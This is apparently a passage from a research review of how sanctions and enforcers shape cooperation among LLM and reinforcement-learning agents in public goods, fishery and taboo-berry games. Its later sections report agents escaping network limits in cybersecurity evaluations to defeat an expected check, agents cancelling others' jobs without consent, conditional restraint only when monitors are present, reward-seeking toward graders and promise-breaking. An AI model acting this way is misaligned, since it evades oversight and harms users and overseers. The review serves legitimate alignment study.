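The experiment covered seven models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. The o1 and o3-mini models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The experimenters ran o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini once each, and the others five times each.

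| Model | Average contribution | In sanctioning group | Gave 15 or more | Gave 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 76.6% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 53.0% | 0% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 83.4% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 92.2% | 0% | 0.06 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 24.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 43.8% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
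| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 10.7% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70.5% | 65.7% | 29.5% | 0.88 |

All four ordinary models contributed more on average than any reasoning model. Their contributions rose and stayed high, while o1-mini's fell to zero. o3-mini at low and medium effort settled on a fixed amount, often 10 tokens. The other two reasoning settings switched between giving a lot and giving nothing.

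However, o3-mini's average contribution rose with each increase in reasoning effort, even though free riding was most common at the highest setting. The ordinary and reasoning models also differ in many ways besides reasoning. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) made a closer comparison by testing reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same families (Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude), and also found more free riding with reasoning.

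Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people in the experiment that inspired the design gave 1.66 punishments per reward. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys 4 tokens in total. Average earnings should therefore be

40 + 0.6 × average contribution − 4 × punishments per agent.

Without punishment, GPT-4o-mini's contributions would have brought it 48.9 tokens per round. It earned 41.4, so punishment must have reduced its earnings by about 7.5. At high effort, o3-mini earned 37.0, less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

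The threat of punishment doesn't seem to explain much of Llama's generosity. When the experimenters reduced the effect of a punishment from 3 tokens to 1, Llama still gave 18.8 tokens on average. When they tripled the price of punishing, it gave 18.5. They ran each variation only once, but a model that contributed mainly to avoid punishment should have given less in both. Among the four ordinary models, about 13.5% of the explanations for contributions mentioned avoiding punishment or retaliation, and 91.5% appealed to cooperation, though a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its choices.

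### The same model with and without enforcers

Researchers can use the sanction-free group to compare one model's behavior with and without enforcers. Agents in that group know that nobody can punish them. The averages above combine both groups, but the percentages are still informative.

At high reasoning effort, o3-mini chose the sanction-free group in 29.5% of its decisions and gave 5 tokens or fewer in 29.5%. The figures were 52.4% and 51.4% for o1-preview, and 72.0% and 69.3% for o1-mini. The simplest explanation is that these models free-rode in the sanction-free group and contributed in the sanctioning group. The decisions that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues quote support this. One o1-preview agent reported that everyone in the sanction-free group, including itself, gave 0 tokens in rounds 6 to 8. It then rejoined the sanctioning group and gave 20.

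GPT-4o-mini behaved differently. It gave 15 tokens or more in 83.4% of its decisions but was in the sanctioning group for only 58.9%. Even if it gave that much every time it was in the sanctioning group, it must also have done so without the threat of punishment in at least 24.5% of its decisions, or about 60% of those it made in the sanction-free group. By the same reasoning, o3-mini at low effort gave more than 5 tokens in at least 87% of its sanction-free decisions.

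Llama, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o almost never left the sanctioning group, and o3-mini at medium effort never did, so there is almost no evidence of how these models would act without enforcers. Two of the three highest average contributions came from this set of models.

Even where a model used both groups, self-selection makes the comparison hard to interpret. An agent that already plans to contribute nothing has good reason to join the group where nobody can punish it, so the lack of punishment explains its choice of group but not its decision to free-ride. Expectations also differ between the groups. An agent that sees members of the sanction-free group giving nothing may match them, as many people do.

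Being punished led one o1-mini agent to leave the sanctioning group and stop contributing. It gave 10 tokens in that group in round 1, and punishments left it with about −10.7 tokens for the round. It then moved to the sanction-free group, where it gave nothing and was still free riding in round 10.

Language models allow a cleaner comparison than people do. An experimenter could save an agent's prompt just after the agent has chosen a group, make a copy that assigns the agent to the other group, and collect a contribution from each version. Both versions would have the same history up to the assignment. If the prompts also described equally generous members in both groups, any consistent difference in contributions would come from the possibility of sanctions.

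### When agents cannot choose

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, avoided self-selection by including a punishment stage in only some runs of the game. Four copies of a Qwen 2.5 model played ten rounds with the same endowment and returns as Fehr and Gächter's experiment. In the punishment stage, an agent could spend 1 token to remove 3 from another. The table gives model sizes in billions of parameters, and its last column shows how much more punishment an agent received for each additional token it contributed.

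| Model size | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, with punishment | Additional punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

A punishment stage raises people's final contributions by about 12 tokens, but it slightly lowered those of language models at every model size. At three of the sizes, the agents punished high contributors more than low ones, as some human groups do, which gave agents a reason to contribute less. The largest model targeted low contributors, but contributions still didn't rise.

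Teo considers the targeting result provisional because it changed with model size and prompt wording. The software also recorded unreadable replies as zero punishment.

Punishment received in one round barely predicted punishment given in the next, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.12. Teo interprets this as a lack of retaliation. But according to the prompt, agents would not learn who had punished them, so they couldn't have known whom to retaliate against.

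Teo's broader explanation uses level-k theory, which ranks players by how many steps ahead they reason. A level-0 player chooses without strategy, a level-1 player responds as well as possible to level-0 players, and so on. Teo proposes that a model retrieves a level that its training associates with the type of game, then keeps to it for the whole game. Unlike people's contributions, the models' contributions did not decline over the rounds. Announcing the final round affected the largest model in only one of the settings tested.

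If Teo's account is right, punishment can hardly deter such a model, because deterrence requires an agent to revise what it expects from free riding. The o1-mini agent that changed groups after being punished clearly revised something, so the account may fit these Qwen models better than language models in general.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) used nearly the same game with twelve open-weight models. Adding punishment reduced final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed the comparison, by as much as 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment (Spearman correlation −0.84). Two models never punished, and their contributions didn't change.

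That correlation doesn't establish which came first, because falling contributions may also attract punishment. Even without a punishment stage, four models contributed 97% or more of their tokens in the last round, so they had little room to improve. But this can't explain why contributions fell, or why punishment failed to help models that had started lower.

Bin Tareaf also found that models can be very sensitive to irrelevant details. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, reversing the order of the two actions in the prompt reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Effects this large make it risky to attribute a difference between two experiments to their punishment rules.

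### Strategies written into the prompt

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, gave agents their attitudes to punishment in advance. Eight agents running on Llama-3-70B split restaurant bills in groups of four, and each could order a budget meal or an expensive one. The prompts assigned four strategies:

- Cooperate and punish defectors.
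- Cooperate, punish defectors and also punish agents that fail to punish.
- Cooperate and never punish.
- Defect until punished, then cooperate from then on.

After each of ten meals, an agent compared its score with that of a randomly chosen agent and copied the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(other's score − own score)).

An agent that was 3 points behind would switch 95% of the time.

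When the researchers left the size of the penalties to the model, the strategy of defecting until punished took over. That strategy disappeared when a punishment took 1 point from the punisher and 3 or 6 from the target. The researchers ran only six simulations, one for each combination of starting strategies and penalties.

Under the fourth strategy, an agent that is punished once cooperates from then on, but it does so because the researchers wrote that rule into its prompt. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues therefore provide evidence about which strategies spread under given penalties, not about whether punishment produces lasting restraint.

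### Responses in context and trained restraint

When a grid-world agent loses apples to a zap, training changes the agent's weights, and the change remains after the game. In the language-model experiments, a punishment leaves a trace only in the prompt's text, so a fresh copy of the model retains nothing from it. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, a punishment from round 1 drops out of the record by round 7. The prompt also repeats the agent's recent explanations, so a conclusion it drew from the punishment can remain there after the record of the punishment is gone.

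A model's behavior in the sanction-free group reflects its earlier training, which may have included text about these games. In 35.9% of their explanations for contributions, defecting agents appealed to the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. GPT-4o-mini's contributions without enforcers aren't evidence that it had internalized restraint through punishment, because nobody had trained it in this game.

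Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* whether in-context experience carries over to a new situation. They put GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 agents in ten-player public goods games without punishment. Each game had zero, one or two programmed players that always contributed everything. The programmed players kept cooperation from declining over ten rounds, but in a one-shot game with "9 new strangers", most agents went back to serving their own interests.

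Hu and colleagues interpret this as compliance rather than internalization. However, the agents carried nothing into the new game except a short summary of their beliefs, so the result may reflect the summary as much as the model.

The existing experiments don't train the models, so to study trained restraint, an experimenter would have to update the weights. One copy of a model could train on its earnings from the game with punishment, and another on its earnings from the game without it. Both would then play in the group without punishment, starting with empty histories, so any difference between them would have to come from training.

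### Newer models and different games

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues collected their data between January and March 2025, and all the models they tested are now old. Bin Tareaf's study is from August 2026, but it also used mostly small, older models. Studies of more recent models used different versions of the game, so they can't show whether the same pattern would appear today.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in four one-shot social dilemmas. The newer models almost always defected, with or without reasoning, which weakens the idea that reasoning itself separates selfish models from cooperative ones. But the prompts told every model to maximize its own points, an instruction that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had avoided. GPT-4o free-rode about 80% of the time in the one-shot public goods game, although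 it had always given more than 5 tokens in the repeated game with two groups.

Tewolde and colleagues then added ways to support cooperation. Contracts, which let players agree on enforceable payments that depended on their actions, brought average earnings 80% of the way from universal defection to full cooperation. Repeating the game brought them 59% of the way, and reputations 23–32%. A contract can act as a sanction that is always enforced, and no player has to give up anything to impose it once everyone has signed.

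*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) compares mechanisms in a simulated marketplace. Costly sanctions, which were left to individual agents, performed worst because self-interested agents left the punishing to others.

Giving the job of punishing to a single leader removes that problem but creates others. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) studied public goods games in which one agent could fine the others and accept payments from them. GPT-5.6 Luna leaders imposed smaller fines on free riders that offered bribes, even when the leaders' instructions put the group's earnings first. In groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents, members rarely offered bribes, but leaders set fines so poorly that the groups lost some of the gains from cooperation.

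## Language-model agents that write rules for a shared fishery

In most of the public goods games, the experimenters decided which punishments were available and how much they took from the target. In some newer fishery games, language-model agents write the rules themselves. Their rules seem to have helped when the lake had enough fish for everyone, but did almost nothing when there wasn't enough. One fishery study switches punishment off partway through, but only for simple rule-following programs, not language models.

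### GovSim and newer models

Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, the best known of these games, in 2024. A group of language-model agents shares a lake, and each month every agent decides how much to catch. The agents also discuss how to manage the lake. The remaining fish reproduce, up to the number the lake can hold, but the stock collapses if the agents keep taking too many. Most groups failed to preserve the stock. Groups did better when the prompt stated what would happen if everyone fished above a certain level.

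Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, extended the game. Five agents fish for up to 12 rounds, and the stock at the start of the next round is

min(capacity, 2 × (stock − total catch)).

When a lake with a capacity of 100 fish is full, the five agents can take 50 every round, because the 50 they leave double back to 100. If each agent takes 12 fish instead of 10, the stock falls to 80, then to 40, and the third harvest empties the lake. A group can also fail by taking too little, because each agent needs 7 fish per round, from its catch or its savings, and drops out for good if it falls short.

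Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs each. When fish were plentiful and agents could talk but not make binding rules, 72.5% of groups lasted all 12 rounds, and 52.5% did so without anyone starving. Rehm attributes the original models' failures to greedy individual agents that took more than the whole group's sustainable catch. Among the newer models, such catches never made up more than about 1% of harvests.

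The models differed widely, however. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded every time, and each agent apparently took just the 7 fish it needed. Claude Haiku 4.5 exhausted the lake in fewer than three rounds on average. Mistral Large 3 agents never collectively took more than the sustainable catch, yet some starved in every run.

### Laws that enforce themselves

In the runs with self-government, each agent can propose one law per round, written as a short Python program. A checker runs the program on a copy of the game and gives the author up to two chances to fix any errors. The agents then vote based on a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. A law that wins a majority runs automatically every round until the agents repeal it.

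Laws can cap catches, move resources between agents and a common treasury, or remove agents from the game. An agent that exceeds its cap loses all of the excess unless a law sets a smaller fraction. With the default penalty, p is 1 and s equals g in the deterrence condition, so overfishing brings neither a gain nor a loss. The penalty can't exceed 100% of the excess, so it works only because enforcement is certain. If the program caught half of all violations, an agent would keep half its excess catch on average. Because enforcement is automatic, agents also give up nothing to punish each other, which removes the problem that led selfish agents in the apple game to stop imposing fines.

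Rehm compared groups with and without laws at three levels of scarcity. The lake starts full with a capacity of 100 at all three levels, but its capacity shrinks at the two scarcer ones. Five agents need 35 fish per round.

| Level | Final capacity | Final sustainable catch | No starvation, without laws | No starvation, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
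| Fatal scarcity | 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, 30 of 40 groups succeeded with laws, compared with 21 of 40 without them, a gain of 22.5 percentage points. The difference is significant on its own (p = 0.035), but not after correction for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.211). Haiku 4.5 accounts for four of the nine additional successes, while Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws than without them.

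It is also unclear whether laws made the agents more restrained. Groups took more than the sustainable catch in about a fifth of rounds, with or without laws. More groups lasted to the end with laws (34, compared with 29 without), and someone starved in fewer of those groups (4, compared with 8). Better sharing could explain part of this improvement.

### What the agents proposed and what they passed

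Across the three levels, the agents made 2,171 valid proposals and passed 531 of them. The table gives the main types.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch caps | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare, such as payments to poorer agents | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the ballot naming who would go | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal only if a later condition is met | 4.5% | 7.1% |

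Removing an agent resembles a zap in the apple game, because both take a harvester out of play. But most of the removal laws that Rehm prints select agents by their position in a list, by how long they have been in the game, or because they can't catch enough to survive. These laws protect the lake by reducing the number of agents that live off it, whether or not those agents have overfished.

Under fatal scarcity, a sustainable catch of 28 fish can feed only four agents. Only one group with laws avoided starvation at this level, and it had passed a law removing four of its five members, including the agent that wrote it. The vote was 3–2, and three of the four removed agents voted for the law. Rehm's main measure excludes members removed by vote, so it counts this group as a success even though only one fisher was left.

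Rehm also tried three changes to the game at this level. Extended reasoning and a starting treasury of 100 units each raised the success rate to 27.5%. All eleven groups that succeeded with extended reasoning removed members, whereas ten of the eleven that succeeded with a treasury kept all five agents. When one agent could enact laws without a vote, 15% of groups succeeded, which was not a significant improvement.

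The framing of the choice strongly affected how agents voted. In a separate test, they approved a removal law 8% of the time when the ballot named an agent that would leave at once, but 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a future shortage. Under fatal scarcity, agents accepted their own removal in 91% of votes after reading a note that praised communal sacrifice, and in 2.5% after reading one that urged self-interest. Such large swings suggest that the agents had no settled preference for or against sacrifice.

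Rehm never repealed the laws of a group that had lived under them. While a cap is in force, a modest catch is weak evidence of an agent's own restraint, because the program takes back any excess. A test could repeal all the laws halfway through, then compare the agents' catches with those of groups that faced the same stock but never had laws.

### An agreed norm with peers to enforce it

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) leave enforcement to the agents. Each agent decides how much effort to put into fishing and whether to punish another agent at some loss to itself. The prompts don't explain how effort affects the long-run harvest, so agents must learn this from results. Each round, the group votes on a norm written in ordinary language.

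Before testing language models, Gupta and colleagues ran the game with ten simple programs. Each program sometimes inspected another and might punish it for exceeding the group's limit. Programs also sometimes copied the strategy of a more successful peer. When the researchers disabled punishment at step 15, cooperation collapsed faster and the stock ran down sooner than when punishment continued.

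This result is unsurprising given the copying rule, which is the formula used by the agents splitting restaurant bills, with an added factor for how strongly success affects copying. If that factor is 1, overfishing earns 2 more units per round than restraint, and overfishers lose 10 units in a third of rounds, then an overfisher averages 1.3 units less per round than a restrained neighbor, and the neighbor copies it 21% of the time. Without the penalty, the overfisher earns 2 units more, and the neighbor copies it 88% of the time. Because the programs kept learning after punishment ended, the experiment shows how restraint declines under new incentives but doesn't test whether a fixed policy would have stayed restrained.

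In games played by language models, Gupta and colleagues kept punishment available but removed voting, information about successful peers, or both. Groups with neither lasted an average of 16.2 rounds out of a maximum of 50. Groups with only the information about peers lasted 17.6 rounds, and groups with only voting lasted 27.1. The average across all conditions was 21.0 rounds.

Groups that could punish but had no agreed norm therefore didn't last long, although the comparison doesn't show how much punishment contributed. This fits the human experiments in which fines worked better alongside a stated norm. Voting alone didn't always work either, since groups of GPT-4o agents lasted only 16.7 rounds with it.

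### Large groups and scarce energy

Two other studies cover agents with no institution. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies as code for users who were either selfish or concerned for the group. In the common-pool game, each agent harvests either moderately or intensively. It sees how many others harvested moderately in the previous round, but not which ones, so it can't single out an overharvester.

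The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of more successful peers. On a scale from the worst possible total harvest (0%) to the best (100%), groups of four ended up at 91%. Groups of 64 ended up at 15%, and 81% of their users had chosen the selfish attitude.

The game's rules help explain the difference. At full stock, an agent that switches to intensive harvesting for one round gains 2 units. If everyone harvests moderately in the next round, its own harvest is smaller by 0.31 units in a group of four, but by only 0.016 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues conclude that large groups need supporting institutions such as reputations, communication or limits on what agents can do, but they didn't test any.

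In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four agents draw on a shared energy reserve that replenishes itself. They can't communicate or see what the others did. They are told to keep their own electricity service going and warned that heavy use can reduce later capacity for everyone.

The reserve lasted when its maximum replenishment could meet the agents' demand. This is little evidence of restraint, because agents that requested everything they needed would also have preserved it. When demand was 20% above maximum replenishment, 29 of 30 runs emptied the reserve. The agents could have avoided this by cutting flexible demand or contributing more of their daytime surplus.

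Self-interest alone doesn't explain the depletion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that self-interested users with a discount factor of 0.95 per round would preserve the reserve, while those with a factor of 0.90 would deplete it about as much as the models did. The models may have planned poorly, misunderstood how the reserve replenishes or failed to coordinate. More reasoning greatly reduced the shortfall for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but not for GPT-5.4 Mini or Grok 4.3.

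### Institutions that punish automatically

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts, repeated play and reputations in their CoopEval benchmark, and also tested mediators. Agents can hand their decision to a mediator, which follows a rule everyone knows in advance. For example, the mediator might cooperate if every player has delegated to it and defect otherwise.

In the study's prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 points each if both delegate to such a mediator. If only one delegates, the mediator defects against the other, which can then earn at most 1. Losing the other player's cooperation acts as a sanction that neither player has to decide to impose.

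Without any mechanism, average earnings were 7% of the way from universal defection to full cooperation. Mediators raised this to 70%, more than repeated play but less than contracts. None of the games involved a common-pool resource, so this ranking of mechanisms may not hold for a fishery.

The comparison between repeated play and reputations is the closest to a test of removing an enforcer. In repeated play, the victim of a defection can retaliate in the next round. With reputations, agents change partners every round, so only strangers who see the defector's record can respond. Reputations raised earnings much less than repeated play did, and less still when agents also saw the records of their partner's earlier partners. The models used this information poorly, cooperating less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record.

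Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most. Cooperation rose to between 90% and 100% with repeated play, mediators or contracts. Without such a mechanism, cooperation started low and fell almost to zero. Selection favored cooperative models while a mechanism rewarded cooperation, but the simulations don't show how those models would behave if the mechanism were removed.

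### When peers have to step in

Agents may fail to enforce a standard even when they all share the same goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had teams of one manager and eight coders build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and spend at most an average of $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models.

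Having coders review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, helped more, but unevenly across models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification.

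Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole system for safety failures, and more likely to ignore or explain away the problems they found. The task involved no shared stock and no sanctions, so it is only an analogy for punishment. Still, the coding agents let problems pass even though they lost no points for speaking up. Rewarding enforcers, as the berry game did, might therefore not be enough if each agent leaves enforcement to the others.

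In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that do compete for a resource. In one test, each of 4 to 16 researchers had an agent, and all the agents shared a computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. Teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Claude Sonnet 5. A single agent serving all the researchers achieved 64% and 32%, and teams that couldn't communicate achieved 7% and 2%.

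Many agents did nothing, especially in large teams. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models canceled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than others in the same scenario. But the higher scores aren't evidence of fair enforcement, because taking a rival's share, like using the beam in the apple game, can free up a resource whether or not the rival has misused it.

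Adding a lead with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams' results at every size. When the lead had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users did better than the single agent. This suggests that relying on peers to keep each other in line is risky, and that one agent should have clear responsibility for the shared resource. A lead can also cause problems, as when leaders took bribes in the public goods games.

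Clear rules sometimes worked without a lead. In another test, four agents competed to get code changes merged before a deadline. Teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5. With a lead and a known order of priority, both reached 97%. Opus 5 teams did about as well with the order alone, and so did Sonnet 5 teams once their instructions also told them to drop the lowest-priority change. Paliskara and colleagues wrote the order into the prompts, so the agents were following an instruction rather than showing restraint learned from sanctions. Deleting the order from the prompts partway through a run would show whether the agents kept to it.

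## What reinforcement learning teaches when an enforcer is sometimes absent

The basic deterrence condition, p × s > g, assumes that an enforcer is always around. If enforcers come and go, and the agent can't tell when they are present, restraint pays in every episode as long as

f × p × s > g,

where f is the share of episodes with enforcers. The other terms are unchanged, except that p is now the chance of a sanction when enforcers are present.

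In the berry game, a harmless taboo berry was worth 4 points and the fine was 35. If enforcers catch half of all violations when present, they have to be present in more than 4 / (0.5 × 35), or about 23%, of episodes to deter the agent. Above that threshold, the agent does best to leave the berry alone even in episodes without an enforcer. If enforcers catch only one violation in five, the threshold rises to about 57%.

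The best policy changes when an agent can reliably tell whether enforcers are present. The table gives the average reward per taboo berry when enforcers catch half of all violations.

| Policy | Enforcers in 10% of episodes | In 50% | In 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always eat | 2.25 | −4.75 | −11.75 |
| Never eat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eat only when enforcers are absent | 3.6 | 2 | 0.4 |

The conditional policy earns the most in every column. Its lead over the next best policy measures how much an agent gains by learning to recognize enforcers. That lead peaks at about 3.1 points per berry when enforcers are present in 23% of episodes, the same rate at which hidden enforcement starts to work. A designer who uses the fewest hidden enforcers that still work therefore gives the agent the strongest incentive to detect them. With enforcers in 90% of episodes, the lead is only 0.4 points, and an agent might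 never learn to recognize a subtle sign of their presence.

### Clues about who is watching

Most signs of whether an enforcer is present are imperfect. With these payoffs, an agent should eat the berry whenever it puts the chance of an enforcer below 23%. Suppose enforcers are present in half the episodes, and the agent guesses from its surroundings whether they are there. If its guesses are right 70% of the time, there is a 30% chance of an enforcer when it guesses that there is none, so it should not eat. If they are right 80% of the time, that chance falls to 20% and it should eat, even though enforcement hasn't changed. With enforcers in 90% of episodes, its guesses would have to be right about 97% of the time for eating to be worthwhile.

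An agent with a memory can also test whether enforcers are present by breaking the rule. Suppose enforcers stay for a whole episode or not at all, and any zap follows immediately. The agent could eat taboo berries until the first zap, then stop. In an episode without enforcers, it gains 4 points per berry. In one with enforcers, it eats about two berries before the zap and loses 27 points overall. If enforcers are present in half the episodes, this policy beats restraint when each episode offers at least seven berries. With 20 berries per episode, enforcers would need to be present in about 75% of episodes to deter the agent, rather than 23%.

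Designers could prevent this by deciding separately for each berry whether anyone is watching. Going unpunished for taking one berry would then give the agent no information about whether anyone is watching the next.

Economists have studied a similar problem with audits. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent if evidence of a violation survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't learn in advance whether an audit is coming, and the designer can make the sanction as large as necessary. If an agent can pay to find out whether an audit is coming, deterrence requires a minimum audit rate that larger sanctions can't reduce.

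In the berry game, suppose checking for enforcers takes effort worth 1 point per berry. An agent that checks can eat safely in episodes without enforcers, so it gains an average of 4 × (1 − f) points per berry, where f is the fraction of episodes with enforcers. Checking is therefore worthwhile when enforcers are present in fewer than 75% of episodes, whether the fine is 35 points or 3,500.

Expecting an enforcer can also lead an agent to hide what it does instead of stopping. Gans and Holden discuss a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents already had the answers they were supposed to find, but they kept attacking other systems because they expected a check on how they had obtained those answers and wanted to defeat it. OpenAI's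 automated grader made no such check.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that if violations still increase expected reward under an imperfect monitor, training can favor treating safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what the designers want. Additional training in good conduct may not solve this, because an agent that can distinguish that training from its ordinary tasks can learn to follow the rules only during that training, just as the conditional policy avoids the berry only around enforcers. Baum adds that more training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor, which lowers p in the deterrence condition.

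More capable agents will probably be harder to deter with hidden enforcement, so an enforcement rate that restrains one model could fail to restrain its successor. OpenAI reports that language models seem to become more aware of their situation as they become more capable, and that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations.

If enforcers leave for good, an agent that keeps learning will eventually lose its restraint, though more enforcement during training delays this. Suppose the agent trained with hidden enforcers in half the episodes, so it expects to lose 8.75 points in fines for each taboo berry. Each time it eats one, it moves that estimate 1% of the way toward what actually happened. It would have to eat 78 berries unpunished before the estimate fell below 4 points. If it eats them only through random exploration, about once every 20 episodes,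 this takes around 1,560 episodes. If enforcers had been present in 90% of training episodes, it would take 137 berries.

### Goals that earn the same reward

Even when hidden enforcement works perfectly, an agent earns the same reward whether it avoids taboo berries because it fears punishment or because it dislikes them. CoinRun had the same ambiguity because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Running right earned as much reward as seeking the coin, and the agents learned to run right.

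Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues counted such cases separately from capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck. An agent that strips an orchard after the enforcers leave is an example, since it still harvests competently but pursues the wrong goal.

Varying the coin's position helped when *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the experiment. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere in the level. Varying the presence of enforcers doesn't help in the same way. Moving the coin rewards agents that seek it, as the designers want, but an episode visibly without enforcers rewards agents that take the berry, so it favors the goal the designers are trying to avoid.

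*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how training can spread a trait that it doesn't directly reward. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. According to the equation's main term, a trait spreads in proportion to its covariance with success. In a small simulation that rewarded only the quality of an action, a trait became more common if it tended to accompany good actions and rarer if it tended to accompany bad ones. A trait that no action displays can't spread, because training has nothing to reinforce.

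Suppose an untrained agent leaves the taboo berry in 30% of its attempts because it fears enforcers, leaves it in 20% because it dislikes the berry, and eats it in the other 50%. When enforcers are hidden, both kinds of restraint earn the same reward. If each kind grows in proportion to how common it is and how much more it earns than average, fear stays one and a half times as common as dislike. Now suppose enforcers are absent in half the episodes and the agent can see when they are. Acting from fear then earns an average of 2 points, because the agent eats the berry when nobody is watching, while acting from dislike still earns 0, so fear gradually displaces dislike.

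The starting mixture matters in this example. A language model may have learned something like a dislike of overharvesting from human writing, but a grid-world agent starts without one and would have to find it by chance.

Fear of enforcers also covers several motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that wanting high reward in the current episode is only one possibility, and that some related motives are at least as plausible but carry different risks.

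### What language models believe about their graders

Much of the reinforcement learning used to train language models relies on a grader. A low score works much like a fine, although the grader doesn't guard a common resource. A model could learn to do what the grader rewards instead of what its developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking and measure how much a model's behavior changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

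Reward-seeking can produce good behavior. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that sees a way to cheat on a programming task, reasons that graders would probably catch it, and refrains. The model is deterred, and as long as the grader reliably catches cheating, its output looks the same as that of a model with no wish to cheat.

To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one behavior and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They described only what each authority wanted, not how AI models behaved, so that the models couldn't simply imitate an example. The main measure was

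rate of a behavior when the grader favors it − rate when the grader opposes it.

The other authority always took the opposite side, so a positive difference meant the model leaned toward the grader. This opposition was necessary because, in preliminary tests with only one authority, models assumed the others would agree with it.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the authority that a version had been trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four coding evaluations.

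The researchers then tested four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On neutral questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, later checkpoints favored the grader's preference more, on average across 14 evaluations. Training made much less difference when the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader.

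In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, even though using it would let the model complete its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

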